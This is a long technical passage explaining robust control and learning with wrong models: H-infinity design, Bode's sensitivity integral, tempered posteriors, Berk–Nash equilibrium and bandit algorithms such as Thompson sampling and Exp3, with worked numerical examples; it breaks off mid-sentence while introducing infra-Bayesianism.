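In the one-line reactor, a stray signal n at the heater changes the temperature by n a minute later, and the controller u = −1.1x responds with −1.1n. So |T| is 1.1 at every frequency, and the loop tolerates any relative error below 1/1.1, or 91%. This agrees with the range of 0.09 to 1.91 found earlier for the heater's strength m.

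The same test also covers errors that no value of m describes, such as a heater that acts a minute late. The delay hardly matters for slow signals, but a signal that reverses every minute arrives with the wrong sign, a relative error of 200%. With the original controller, |W·T| is then 2.2, and the reactor does oscillate with growing swings. The gentler controller u = −0.3x has a |T| of 1.5 for slow signals and only 0.17 for the fastest. With the delay, its |W·T| never exceeds 0.33, so the loop is stable. But without the delay, it removes only a fifth of each deviation per minute, while the original controller removes all of it.

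### Errors of known structure

A bound on the size of the model error can allow far more errors than the designer needs to guard against. Kwakernaak gives the example of a single uncertain parameter that has a large effect on the plant. W must be large to cover that effect, and it then also covers many errors that could never occur. A controller may therefore fail the test even though no possible value of the parameter would make the closed loop unstable. Kwakernaak considers the test best suited to high-frequency errors from neglected dynamics, which can occur anywhere within the bound.

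Structure matters most when a plant has several inputs. Imagine a plant with two valves, each with its own error. At some frequency, a disturbance at the first valve reaches the second magnified by 4, while a disturbance at the second reaches the first reduced to 0.04 of its size. Neither valve's disturbance comes back to it directly. If the relative errors are δ₁ and δ₂, a signal can only return to where it started by passing through both, with a total gain of

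4 × 0.04 × |δ₁||δ₂| = 0.16|δ₁||δ₂|.

This stays below 1 as long as both errors are under 250%. A test that ignores the structure also allows for an error that carries signals from one valve to the other. With the factor of 4, such an error completes a loop that can become unstable at an error of only 25%, so the test cannot guarantee stability beyond 25%. Testing one valve at a time overstates the tolerance. With δ₂ at zero, no value of δ₁ causes instability, so each valve seems to tolerate an error of any size.

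The *structured singular value*, written μ, is the reciprocal of the size of the smallest error with the given structure that destabilises the loop. For the two valves it is 1/2.5 = 0.4. Doyle introduced the name in 1982. In general μ is hard to compute, but engineers can bound it by changing the units of the signals. With suitable units at the second valve, the factors 4 and 0.04 both become 0.4, and the unstructured test then gives the right answer. Safonov and Fan report that the best rescaling gives the exact value of μ if there are at most three separate errors of unknown size and delay.

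Lehtomaki (1981), in *Practical Robustness Measures in Multivariable Control System Analysis*, showed that tests that use the structure of the error can guarantee stability for larger errors than tests that use only its size. This helps only if the assumed structure is right. If the two valves share an air supply, so that one affects the other, the 25% limit may apply.

### H-infinity design

So far the controller has been given. Kwakernaak points out that choosing one by minimising the peak of |W·T| can be useless. If the plant is stable on its own, switching the controller off makes T zero, which gives perfect robustness but leaves the plant uncontrolled.

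A common remedy is to require

|w₁S|² + |w₂T|² < 1 at every frequency,

where w₁ is large at the low frequencies where disturbances matter, and w₂ is large at the high frequencies where the model is poor. As S and T add up to 1, the sum of their squares is at least one half. If both weights exceed about 1.41 at the same frequency, no controller can meet the requirement. The designer then has to accept weaker performance there or find a better model.

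The *H-infinity norm* of a response is its peak over all frequencies, and *H-infinity control* is the design of a controller that minimises this peak. George Zames started the subject in 1979 by minimising the peak of S. The peak is also the largest factor by which the loop can amplify a disturbance, where size is the square root of energy. An LQG controller minimises an average over disturbances with a known distribution, whereas an H-infinity controller minimises the effect of the worst disturbance of a given energy.

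For years these controllers were hard to compute. *State-space solutions to standard H2 and H∞ control problems* gave a simple test of whether any controller keeps the norm below a chosen level γ. The designer solves two matrix equations of the kind used in LQG design, then checks that the solutions are positive and their product is not too large. The designer can lower γ until the test fails.

### A game that needs no coin

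Kwakernaak describes H-infinity control as a game in which the designer picks a controller and nature picks the worst disturbance. The disturbance represents the model's error, which adds a signal to the loop. The energy of that signal is limited by the signal that drives the error. A controller that keeps the loop's response small for every disturbance therefore also handles those that a bounded error can produce.

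One step of the reactor is enough to see how the game works. Suppose the temperature is about to be one degree above target. The designer chooses a control u and nature a disturbance w. The designer pays for effort and for the remaining deviation, while nature pays γ² per unit of energy, so the designer's net cost is

u² + (1 + u + w)² − γ²w².

When γ² = 2, nature's best reply to a given u is w = 1 + u, which makes the cost u² + 2(1 + u)². The designer minimises this with u = −2/3, and the cost is 2/3. If nature instead moves first and commits to w = 1/3, the designer's best reply is again u = −2/3, and the cost is again 2/3. Neither player gains from moving second, even though neither randomises. Such a pair of choices is called a *saddle point*.

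The thermostat with two settings needed a random mixture to reach this position, because it could not choose anything between low and high heat. The reactor's heating can take any value, and the cost is convex in u, so randomising u gives a higher expected cost than fixing it at its average. For example, if the designer uses a fair coin to choose between u = −2/3 + 0.3 and u = −2/3 − 0.3, the expected cost is 0.18 higher than at u = −2/3, whatever w is. Randomising doesn't help nature either, because its payoff is concave in w, so a fixed disturbance does better than a random one with the same average.

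*On the Regret of H∞ Control* (Karapetyan, Iannelli and Lygeros, 2022) sets out the same game over many steps. If γ is large enough and the controller can measure the whole state, the total cost is strictly convex in the control and strictly concave in the disturbance. Both players then have best strategies that multiply the current state by fixed matrices. So the robust controller is a deterministic feedback law, like the LQG one but with different gains. If the actuator could only be on or off, there would again be a reason to randomise.

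If γ is too small, nature can make the cost arbitrarily large. In the one-step game, this happens when γ² is below 1. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (2026) describes the same threshold in a setting where the disturbance represents other players' possible actions. Randomising does not lower the threshold here, because the spread of u does not affect the w² terms.

*On the Invariance of Risk-Sensitive LQR Gain Under Input Randomization* (Jang, 2026) confirms this for a close relative of the H-infinity controller. Adding random noise to the control leaves the best feedback gain unchanged and always raises the cost. The protection against disturbances comes from the gain, but engineers may still want the noise to detect an attacker who replays old sensor readings to fool the controller, because those readings will not contain the controller's latest random signal.

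A controller designed for the worst case gives up some performance when the worst case does not occur. With no disturbance, the robust choice of −2/3 has a cost of 0.56, compared with 0.50 for the ordinary choice of −1/2. Karapetyan and colleagues compare the H-infinity controller with one that knows all disturbances in advance. The H-infinity controller's extra cost is at most k₁g + k₂g², where g is the size of the difference between the actual disturbance and the worst case, and k₁ and k₂ are constants.

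### Three routes to one controller

A *risk-sensitive* controller faces noise with a known distribution but weighs large costs heavily. It minimises

(1/θ) log E[e^(θ × cost)],

where θ sets the dislike of risk. In the reactor step, let w be Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 and set θ = 1/4. The expression works out as u² + 2(1 + u)² plus a constant, which is exactly what the designer minimised in the game. So a designer who believes the noise model and fears large costs chooses u = −2/3 as well.

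Applying the multiplier rule to the noise also leads to this choice. Shifting the mean of a unit Gaussian by w gives a distribution whose relative entropy from the original is w²/2. With a penalty weight λ = 1/θ = 4, the penalty for the shift is 2w², the same as in the game. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (2021) states that, over many steps and with matching parameters, the risk-sensitive problem, the disturbance problem and the game lead to the same feedback gain.

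Glover and Doyle (1988) found an early form of this link in *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers*. Usually many controllers satisfy a given H-infinity bound. The one that maximises a certain entropy integral (a property of the closed loop, not the relative entropy above) is the risk-sensitive controller for a system that runs indefinitely.

This may seem to contradict what happened to LQG controllers, where assuming more noise did not protect against errors in the response to control. The difference is in how the permitted error grows. Petersen, James and Dupuis (2000), in *Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints*, allow any noise distribution within a certain relative entropy of the nominal one. In Petersen's later overview the limit is

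R(ν‖μ) ≤ E[½ Σ|z|² + d],

where μ is the nominal distribution, ν the true one, and z a signal made up of the state and the control. The constant d covers disturbances from outside. The z term lets the distortion grow when the controller acts more strongly, which a larger variance in an LQG model does not do. To find the best controller, one turns the limit into a penalty, solves a risk-sensitive problem for each size of penalty, and picks the penalty that gives the lowest guaranteed cost.

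The designer must still decide which signals go into z and where the noise enters. If the model has no noise at the heater, no permitted distortion can represent a faulty heater, because relative entropy is infinite when a distortion gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under the model.

### Bode's sensitivity integral

No choice of controller avoids a certain trade-off. In the 1940s Hendrik Bode proved that, for a stable feedback loop,

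∫₀^∞ ln|S| dω = 0,

provided that the system is linear with a single loop, the plant and the controller are both stable on their own, and the loop gain falls off faster than 1/ω at high frequencies. Where |S| is below 1, feedback reduces disturbances and the logarithm is negative. Somewhere else |S| must be above 1, and feedback makes disturbances worse. Stein (2003) compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt from one place to another but never gets rid of any.

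Suppose a designer wants to cut disturbances to a tenth at all frequencies up to 10 radians per second. That contributes 10 × ln 0.1 = −23 to the integral of ln|S|. If the loop offsets all of this between 10 and 50 radians per second, ln|S| has to average 23/40 = 0.58 there, so the geometric mean of |S| is about 1.8. If the loop has to offset it between 10 and 20 radians per second, the geometric mean is 10.

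Stein argues that practically all of the compensating increase in sensitivity has to occur within the *available bandwidth*, the range of frequencies where the multiplicative error stays well below 1. In theory, the increase could be spread so thinly over higher frequencies that it would be negligible. But he points out that this requires the loop gain to follow a precise curve over a very wide range, and real plants do not behave predictably at high frequencies. The error bound therefore limits performance even at frequencies where the model is good.

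A large |S| also reduces robustness. Where |S| is 1.8, |T| lies between 0.8 and 2.8, because S and T add up to 1. The loop then tolerates a relative error of 125% at best and 36% at worst.

For an unstable plant the integral equals π times the sum of the growth rates of its unstable modes, so the increases in log sensitivity must outweigh the reductions. Stein's example is balancing a stick on one's hand. A stick of length ℓ falls at a rate of about √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration of gravity, and he puts a person's available bandwidth at 10 to 15 radians per second. At 12 radians per second, the lowest achievable peak sensitivity is 2.3 for a one-metre stick and 13 for a ten-centimetre one. With a peak of 13, L passes within 0.08 of −1, the value at which the loop becomes unstable, so a very small error in the person's response is enough to drop the stick.

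The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, had the same problem. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, rechecks Stein's calculation. With an unstable mode of 6 radians per second, good performance up to 3 and an available bandwidth of 40, the peak sensitivity cannot be lower than about 1.7. Military aircraft are usually required to tolerate an extra delay of an eighth of a cycle, which is guaranteed only if the peak is below 1.3. Design teams had argued for years about who was at fault, but Stein's short calculation would have shown that the aircraft could barely meet the requirement. Grauer confirms Stein's numbers but disputes his reason for a bandwidth of 40. Stein attributed the limit mainly to vibrations of the airframe, which in fact began at about 70 radians per second. Even with a bandwidth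 of 70, the smallest possible peak would be about 1.4, still above 1.3.

### When the real error exceeds the bound

Performance degrades before the error reaches the bound. By the factorisation used for the small-gain condition, the true sensitivity is the nominal sensitivity divided by 1 + WTδ. If |WT| is 0.5 at some frequency, a permitted error can double the effect of disturbances there, and if |WT| is 0.9, it can increase the effect tenfold. Stability alone is a weak guarantee, so designers usually also limit how much performance may degrade.

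Beyond the bound, the outcome depends on which error occurs. If the peak of |W·T| is 0.8, the loop is still safe for errors up to 25% larger than the designer assumed. Some error just above that limit will destabilise it, but many much larger ones won't. With the low-gain controller u = −0.3x, for example, the small-gain condition guarantees stability for heater strengths between 0.33 and 1.67. The reactor actually remains stable up to 7, because a stronger heater compensates for the controller's low gain. The theory gives no probabilities, so the designer can't use it to judge how worried to be about an error of 1.1 times the bound.

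Some departures from the model fall outside the kind of error that the bound covers. Stein stresses that a loop with an unstable plant is only *locally* stable, because every actuator has a limit. Suppose the reactor's equipment can change the temperature by at most 5 degrees a minute. Without control, a deviation of 50 degrees grows by 5 degrees a minute, so above 50 degrees the reactor runs away even at full cooling. Making |W·T| as small as possible gives no protection against a disturbance that pushes the temperature that far.

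### Choosing and checking the bound

According to Lehtomaki, mathematics can determine how much error a loop tolerates, but judging whether the expected errors are among those tolerated requires an understanding of the physics of the plant and the assumptions behind the model. He complains that models rarely come with a statement of the inputs for which they are valid, as there is "no 'truth in modelling' law" in systems theory.

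Engineers have traditionally measured or simulated variants of the plant and drawn W above the largest relative error. *dkpy* (2025), a software package for robust control, automates this. In its example, the program takes 40 variants of an aircraft actuator, compares several ways of expressing the error, and fits a tight curve over the form that gives the smallest error. It selects multiplicative error, but the 40 variants had been generated from a multiplicative error. The example therefore checks the fitting procedure, but doesn't show whether the errors of 40 real actuators, or of a forty-first, would stay under the curve.

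Recent work tries to derive the error bound from measurements of the plant. *Robust Data-Driven Controller Synthesis from Sampled and Uncertain Frequency Response Estimates* (Spin, Heemels and colleagues, 2026) replaces the parametric model with the plant's measured response at a finite number of frequencies. Noise makes each measurement uncertain, so the method surrounds it with a region that contains the true value with a chosen probability. Earlier methods often enforced the stability condition only at the measured frequencies, but this one interpolates between neighbouring regions and enforces it over the whole frequency range. Spin and colleagues tested the resulting controller on an industrial wire bonder, a machine that attaches fine wires to computer chips.

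The method still assumes that no resonance is narrow enough to fit between two measured frequencies, where interpolation would miss it. Its probabilities also apply to only one frequency at a time. If measurements at 100 frequencies are independent and each region has a 99% chance of containing the true value, the chance that all 100 do is only 37%. To be 99% sure of all of them, the designer needs about 99.99% at each frequency, which requires larger regions and a more cautious controller.

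The size of those regions depends on the assumed noise. Spin and colleagues assume Gaussian noise. *Distributionally Robust Frequency Response Estimation Using Non-Steady-State Frequency-Domain Data* (2026) instead allows for a set of noise distributions and bounds the error of the estimated response at a stated confidence level. It also includes simulations with Cauchy noise, which are useful as stress tests, but the bound does not cover them because Cauchy noise has occasional enormous values that put it outside the set.

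*Conformal prediction* bounds a model's error with a chosen probability, without assuming any particular distribution. *Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses it to replace a worst-case limit on the error that nobody could verify. If an engineer has recorded 99 prediction errors, the next error has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of them. This requires only that the old and new errors be *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order.

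That condition is harder to meet in control than it looks, because a new controller takes the plant to different states, where the model may be more or less accurate than in the records, and wear makes later errors unlike earlier ones. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) also relies on exchangeability, and its guarantees hold with high probability over a limited period. Bounds of this kind are probabilistic, unlike the small-gain condition. This seems acceptable when the bound would otherwise be a guess, as long as the recording conditions resemble those in which the controller will work.

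An engineer can also choose experiments to strengthen the guarantee. *Active Informativity* (2026) selects the control inputs while the system runs, so that each new measurement rules out plants that prevent a better guarantee. In one application, the new data increase how much error in the feedback gain the loop is guaranteed to tolerate. In another, they lower the H-infinity bound that a single controller can achieve for all remaining plants. The method calculates each input instead of drawing it at random. Its guarantees cover every plant consistent with the recorded data, but not a plant that changes afterwards, for example because a bearing starts to wear.

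## Learning when no hypothesis is correct

An engineer who designs for a bounded error usually keeps the same nominal model, whereas a learning agent uses data to choose from a list of models. Enough data will usually single out the right model if it is on the list, but if it isn't, more data can make the agent more confident in a false conclusion.

### The nearest wrong model

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis. After each observation it multiplies that probability by the chance of the observation under the hypothesis, then rescales so that the total is 1. The result is the *posterior*. Suppose a learner considers two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads with probability 0.2 or with probability 0.7, and thinks them equally likely. The coin is in fact fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and each tail multiplies them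 by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The logarithm of the odds therefore rises on average by

½ ln 3.5 + ½ ln 0.375 ≈ 0.136

per toss. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds are about 800,000 to 1 in favour of a false hypothesis.

The relative entropy of the fair coin from the 0.7 hypothesis is 0.087, and from the 0.2 hypothesis it is 0.223, which gives the same difference of 0.136. Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up within the set of hypotheses nearest to the truth in this sense. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) showed in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* how fast this happens, including for models with infinitely many parameters. In a short run, the learner can still favour the hypothesis further from the truth. It favours 0.2 after 43 heads or fewer in 100 tosses,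 which happens about 10% of the time.

Berk also found that the posterior need not settle down. If the two hypotheses are 0.3 and 0.7, they are equally far from a fair coin, and the odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. After 100 tosses this difference is typically about 10, which gives odds of nearly 5,000 to 1. But the difference follows a random walk, so the learner will eventually become just as sure of the other hypothesis.

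A learner that reacts less to each observation can do better. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study a rule that moves only part of the way from the old belief to the Bayesian one:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian update.

The fraction γ shrinks as observations accumulate, for instance as 1/n. The learner's predictions then provably converge to those of the best mixture of the hypotheses. For the fair coin, the learner ends up with a weight of 0.4 on the first hypothesis and 0.6 on the second, so it predicts heads with the true probability, 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.5. A Bayesian ends up predicting 0.7. One drawback of the slower rule is that the final belief can depend on whether the data arrive one at a time or all at once. The rule also can't converge to the true probability if it lies outside the range of the mixtures,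 as with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time.

### Tempered posteriors

Mixtures can also cause trouble. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data in which a fair coin flip determined how each point was generated. After heads, x was a random number between −1 and 1 and y was noise around zero; after tails, both were exactly zero. The learner fitted polynomials of degree up to 50 and wrongly assumed that the noise was the same everywhere. The best predictor, the flat line y = 0, was among these polynomials and had substantial prior probability.

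With 100 points, the Bayesian average of the curves was far from flat and predicted badly. In related experiments, the posterior moved to increasingly complicated models as the data increased. Without the noiseless points, Bayesian learning worked very well. A mixture of curves that agree near x = 0 and scatter elsewhere acts like noise that is small in one place and large in others, which no single curve on the list can do. The mixture therefore gives the data a higher probability than the flat line does, even though its average predicts y less well. Berk's result doesn't rule this out, because known theorems of its kind require conditions that this regression problem doesn't meet.

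The repair is to raise the likelihood, the probability of the data under each hypothesis, to a power η called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

Statisticians call the result a *tempered* or *power* posterior. At η = 1 it is the ordinary posterior, and at η = 0 the data have no effect. Grünwald and van Ommen choose the learning rate η with a method called SafeBayes. One version scores each η by how well single models drawn at random from the posterior would have predicted the next observation, so the score excludes any gain from averaging models that disagree. In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose η ≈ 0.4 and predicted well. The data were artificial, and they left open how often real data behave this way.

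With the two coin hypotheses, tempering only slows the learner down. At η = 0.5 the odds are about 900 to 1 after 100 tosses, and they are back at 800,000 to 1 after 200. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) similarly prove that, for a wide class of models, the learning rate hardly affects predictions once there is a moderate amount of data, whether or not the model is correct. It can matter in small samples. This result is compatible with Grünwald and van Ommen's, because the proof requires the posterior to concentrate around one best model, and Grünwald and van Ommen found trouble where it did not.

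Tempering can help more with estimates of uncertainty. Suppose a designer estimates a room's average temperature from 100 readings and assumes a noise variance of 1 when it is really 4. The posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1, but the estimate's real standard error is 0.2, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true average only about 67% of the time. Setting η = ¼ doubles the interval's width, which corrects its coverage. But the predicted variance of the next reading rises only from 1.01 to 1.04, when it should be about 4. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, adds that a single learning rate cannot in general correct the intervals for several parameters at once.

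Choosing the learning rate η is also difficult. Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, worked with a model of how word meanings change over time, a real application that benefits from tempering. They propose using the lowest η at which the data still look plausible under the fitted model. But *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that in the standard Gaussian linear model this check cannot distinguish between learning rates, for any sample size.

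Jewson also reviews methods that replace the likelihood with a different measure of fit. A Gaussian model penalises a reading by the square of its distance from the average, so if someone types 200 instead of 20 among 100 temperatures, the estimated average rises by 1.8 degrees. With a penalty that levels off for distant readings, the mistake barely changes the estimate. If the 200 came from a fire rather than a typing error, ignoring it would be much worse. Jewson's general point is that more data makes the effect of a wrong prior fade, but usually not that of a wrong model.

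### When actions produce the data

Unlike in the coin and thermometer examples, an agent's actions often determine what it observes, and therefore which wrong model fits best. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) describes a state in which such an agent's actions and beliefs can settle. In a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, the agent's action is optimal given its belief, and its belief assigns probability only to the models that best fit the data this action produces.

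One of their applications is a worker who mistakes a progressive income tax for a flat one. Suppose the worker can earn 1 with low effort or 2 with high effort, and the extra effort costs 0.4. The average tax rate is 25% on the lower income and 50% on the higher one, so low effort is worth 0.75 and high effort is worth 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6. A worker who earns 2 sees a rate of 50%, concludes that low effort would be worth 0.5, and continues with high effort. A worker who earns 1 sees a rate of 25%, expects high effort to be worth 1.1, and switches to it. The only equilibrium is therefore high effort, even though low effort is worth more.

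Such workers are ordinary expected utility maximisers who, as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out, do not worry that their models are wrong. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, gives an example of how this can lead to losses. In each round, an agent may bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one loses 1, and staying out pays nothing. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only two probabilities of heads, 0.9 and 0.4. The 0.4 model is closer to the truth in relative entropy, so the agent comes to believe it, bets on tails forever and loses an average of 0.2 a round. The 0.9 model fits worse but would have led the agent to bet on heads, which is the right bet. Flipping a separate fair coin to choose between heads and tails would have broken even on average.

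Lanzani's own agent updates its beliefs over models in the usual way, but values actions by the multiplier rule and averages the values over models. Its penalty weight λ depends on how well the models have done:

λ = c / D.

D measures how much better, per observation, the best unrestricted distribution fits the past data than the best model on the list does. (Lanzani writes λ for 1/D.) If one of the models is right, D shrinks to zero and the agent ends up maximising expected utility. If all of them fit badly, D stays high and the agent stays cautious.

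In the betting example D settles at 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.081. Under the 0.4 model, the multiplier value of betting on tails is

−λ log(0.6e^(−1/λ) + 0.4e^(1/λ)),

which is negative for λ below about 2.47. The agent therefore stays out if c is below 0.2, and otherwise goes on losing. Staying out is safe but not best, since a bet on heads would earn 0.2 a round.

Lanzani proves that, with a suitable c for the problem, an agent using this rule earns at least what it could guarantee against every outcome in the long run, and does as well as possible when one of its models is nearly right, both up to any small tolerance. In some problems, rules that react systematically more or less strongly to poor fit fail at one or the other. An agent that is too lenient about poor fit ends up in a Berk–Nash equilibrium if its behaviour settles, while one that is too demanding ends up preparing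 for the worst distribution that its models don't completely exclude.

Lanzani's agent may never settle on one action. A central bank might follow a cautious policy whose effects its models predict well, become more confident in them and try a bolder policy. The models then predict poorly, so the bank returns to the cautious policy and the cycle repeats. The result about safety also assumes that the same model fits best whatever the agent does, which is usually false when an agent sees only the payoff of the action it took.

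### A wrong model in a bandit problem

Computer scientists call that situation a *bandit* problem, after slot machines. *Regret* is the difference between the total reward the agent would have received over T rounds by always taking the best action and the total it did receive. The average regret per round approaches zero as T increases if total regret grows like √T, but stays constant if total regret grows in proportion to T.

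Suppose a navigation device sends a driver along one of two routes each day, 1 km or 2 km long. It assumes that travel time is proportional to distance. The short route goes through a permanent traffic jam and takes 10 minutes on average, while the long one takes 5. If the device tries the short route first, it estimates 10 minutes per kilometre and predicts that the long route would take 20. If it tries the long route first, it estimates 2.5 minutes per kilometre, predicts that the short route would take 2.5 minutes, and switches. Any positive time per kilometre makes the short route look faster, so the device never stops choosing it and the driver loses 5 minutes a day on average.

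*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) uses an example with the same structure against OFUL, a leading method for *linear bandits*. In these problems, an action's expected payoff is a weighted sum of d known features. OFUL is deterministic. It keeps a set of weights that fit the data fairly well and picks the action with the highest payoff under any weights in that set, so it tries an action if there is still a realistic chance that it is the best. If the linear model is right, OFUL's regret over T rounds is about d√T. UCB, which is also deterministic, ignores the features and learns about each of K actions separately, and its regret is about √(KT). With 10 features, 10,000 actions and a million rounds, a correct linear model therefore reduces regret from about 100,000 to about 10,000.

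Ghosh and colleagues prove that any algorithm with regret of about d√T on every linear problem must have regret proportional to T on some problem where just one action departs from the linear pattern. On a linear problem with about √T actions, such an algorithm can try inferior actions only about √T times in total, so it must try at least one of them only a few times. If that action's reward is then raised until it is the best action, the algorithm has hardly any data on it, and there is a substantial chance that it keeps ignoring the action. The argument depends only on the average number of tries, so it applies to randomised algorithms too.

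One remedy is to test the model first. The algorithm samples d + 1 actions, predicts the last from the others and changes to UCB if the prediction fails. For the navigation device, this means timing both routes, which shows that the long one doesn't take twice as long. The test works when most actions depart from the linear pattern, but it can easily miss a single exception among thousands of actions.

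### Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling* uses randomness to explore. In each round, the agent draws one model from its posterior and takes the action that is best under that model. It tries different actions while it is unsure and experiments less as it becomes more certain. On linear problems with a correct model, its regret is also about d√T.

In the navigation example this coin is useless, because every model on the list recommends the short route. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, work out what happens when the models disagree. Suppose a firm chooses each day between a high and a low price. Model A predicts an average profit of 3 at the high price and 1 at the low price, and model B predicts the reverse. Daily profits vary around their true average with a variance of 1. Three cases are possible, depending on the truth:

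| True profit, high and low price | What the data support | Long-run behaviour | Average loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 1 | Model A at both prices | Settles on the high price | 0 |
| 2.5 and 3 | At each price, the model that recommends it | Settles on one price, depending on luck | 0 or 0.5 |
| 1.5 and 1 | At each price, the model that recommends the other | Keeps switching | 0.17 |

Dai and colleagues call the second case self-confirming and the third self-defeating. In the third, a day at the high price moves the log-odds by 1 on average towards model B, and a day at the low price moves them by 2 towards model A. These movements balance only if the firm charges the high price two thirds of the time. The firm therefore keeps charging the worse price on a third of days, however much data it collects.

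The algorithm's randomness doesn't cause this pattern. Dai and colleagues note that the same three cases arise under other rules that act on the posterior, and the two-thirds share follows from the balance of evidence alone. Thompson sampling helps the agent choose among its models, but it rarely tries an action that none of them supports. Dai and colleagues expect that an agent with many models will more often settle on one or a few than keep switching among all of them.

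### Inverse-gap weighting

A different method randomises over actions directly. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, start from any regression method that predicts the loss of each of K actions, such as a linear model or a neural network. If b is the action with the lowest predicted loss ŷ_b, their algorithm, SquareCB, takes each other action a with probability

1 / (K + γ(ŷ_a − ŷ_b))

and takes b the rest of the time. This is *inverse-gap weighting*, because an action gets a lower probability the worse it looks. With predicted losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 and γ = 20, the probabilities are about 72%, 20% and 8%.

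If the true average losses fit the regression model, then with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is at most

4√(KT·R) + 8√(KT log(2/δ)),

where R limits how much worse the regression method's total squared error is than that of the best function it could have used. The agent needs no posterior and no set of plausible models. Because every action keeps some probability, a moderate error in the predictions does not exclude any of them completely.

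The performance declines gradually when the model is only approximately right. Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, extended the method to infinitely many actions. On linear problems where the model's predictions are off by ε, their regret is, up to constants and logarithms,

d√T + ε√d·T.

The second term is the loss caused by misspecification, and an earlier lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid it in general. With 16 features and an error ε of 0.01, the agent loses about 0.04 per round indefinitely, and the total exceeds the loss from learning after roughly 160,000 rounds. Earlier algorithms had to know ε in advance, but the agent has no obvious way to measure it. Foster and colleagues remove this requirement by running several copies of the algorithm with different settings and learning which to follow. *Bypassing the Simulator*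 (2023) proves a similar bound, d²√T + √d·εT, for losses that may change adversarially.

For the navigation device, d is 1 and the best linear model is wrong by 5 minutes, so the second term is 5 minutes a day, the same amount the driver was losing. Inverse-gap weighting would occasionally send the driver along the long route, and the device would record the 5-minute trips. But its regression would still have to fit a single time per kilometre, so the device would continue to rank the short route first. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (2021) gives an example in which both a method of this kind and a deterministic, optimistic method fail. The paper's remedy is to monitor the reward and return to an earlier, safer policy if it drops.

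The loss per round can be avoided if the model is badly wrong only about bad actions. *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* assumes that the model's error for each action is at most proportional to how far that action falls short of the best one. The model must then be exactly right about the best action but may be far off about bad ones. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) develops this condition, under which regret can again grow more slowly than T. The navigation device doesn't meet the condition, because its model is badly wrong about the better route.

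### Exp3

Exp3, which Peter Auer and colleagues published in its standard form in 2002, needs no model of the payoffs. It adapts the weighted majority algorithm to an agent that sees only the result of its own action. The agent gives every action a weight and draws one with probability proportional to its weight. If it drew action a with probability p and suffered a loss ℓ, it records an estimated loss of ℓ/p for a and zero for every other action, then lowers a's weight accordingly. Each action's estimate is correct on average over all possible draws, because an action with loss ℓ and probability p gets an estimate of ℓ/p with probability p and zero otherwise, which averages to p × ℓ/p = ℓ.

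For losses between 0 and 1, the expected regret is at most √(2KT ln K) against any sequence of losses fixed in advance. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 167. The agent must randomise to get this guarantee, as it did with the weighted majority algorithm, because an adversary that can predict a deterministic agent can make it lose every round, for a regret of at least 5,000 in this example.

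Exp3 would also find the faster route. If no trip takes more than 20 minutes, the bound allows an average loss of about 20 seconds a day over 10,000 days, compared with 5 minutes under the linear model. But UCB would find it too, without a coin, because the average travel times don't change. What helps on the roads is learning about each route separately, and the coin becomes necessary only if something can anticipate the device's choices. With 10,000 routes instead of two, Exp3's bound is over 40,000 for 10,000 rounds and so guarantees nothing. The table compares the methods, leaving out constants and logarithms:

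| Method | What it randomises | Regret if the linear model is right | Regret if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFUL | Nothing | d√T | Can be proportional to T |
| Thompson sampling | Which model to act on | d√T | Can be proportional to T |
| Inverse-gap weighting | Which action to take | d√T | d√T + ε√d·T |
| UCB | Nothing | √(KT) | √(KT), if average payoffs stay fixed |
| Exp3 | Which action to take | √(KT) | √(KT), even if payoffs change |

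Exp3 still needs someone to list the actions and bound the losses. Its regret compares the agent only with the best single action on the losses that actually occurred. If the environment reacts to what the agent does, as an adaptive adversary can, another action might have led to quite different losses, which this regret does not measure.

### Infra-Bayesianism

An agent is smaller than the world around it, so it cannot hold a hypothesis that describes everything. The AI alignment theorists Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* to let such an agent learn with partial hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, which can make a definite claim about one part of the environment and leave the rest open. The agent values a policy under each hypothesis by how well it does under the worst distribution in the set, as in the maxmin rule, and uses data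 to learn which hypotheses hold.

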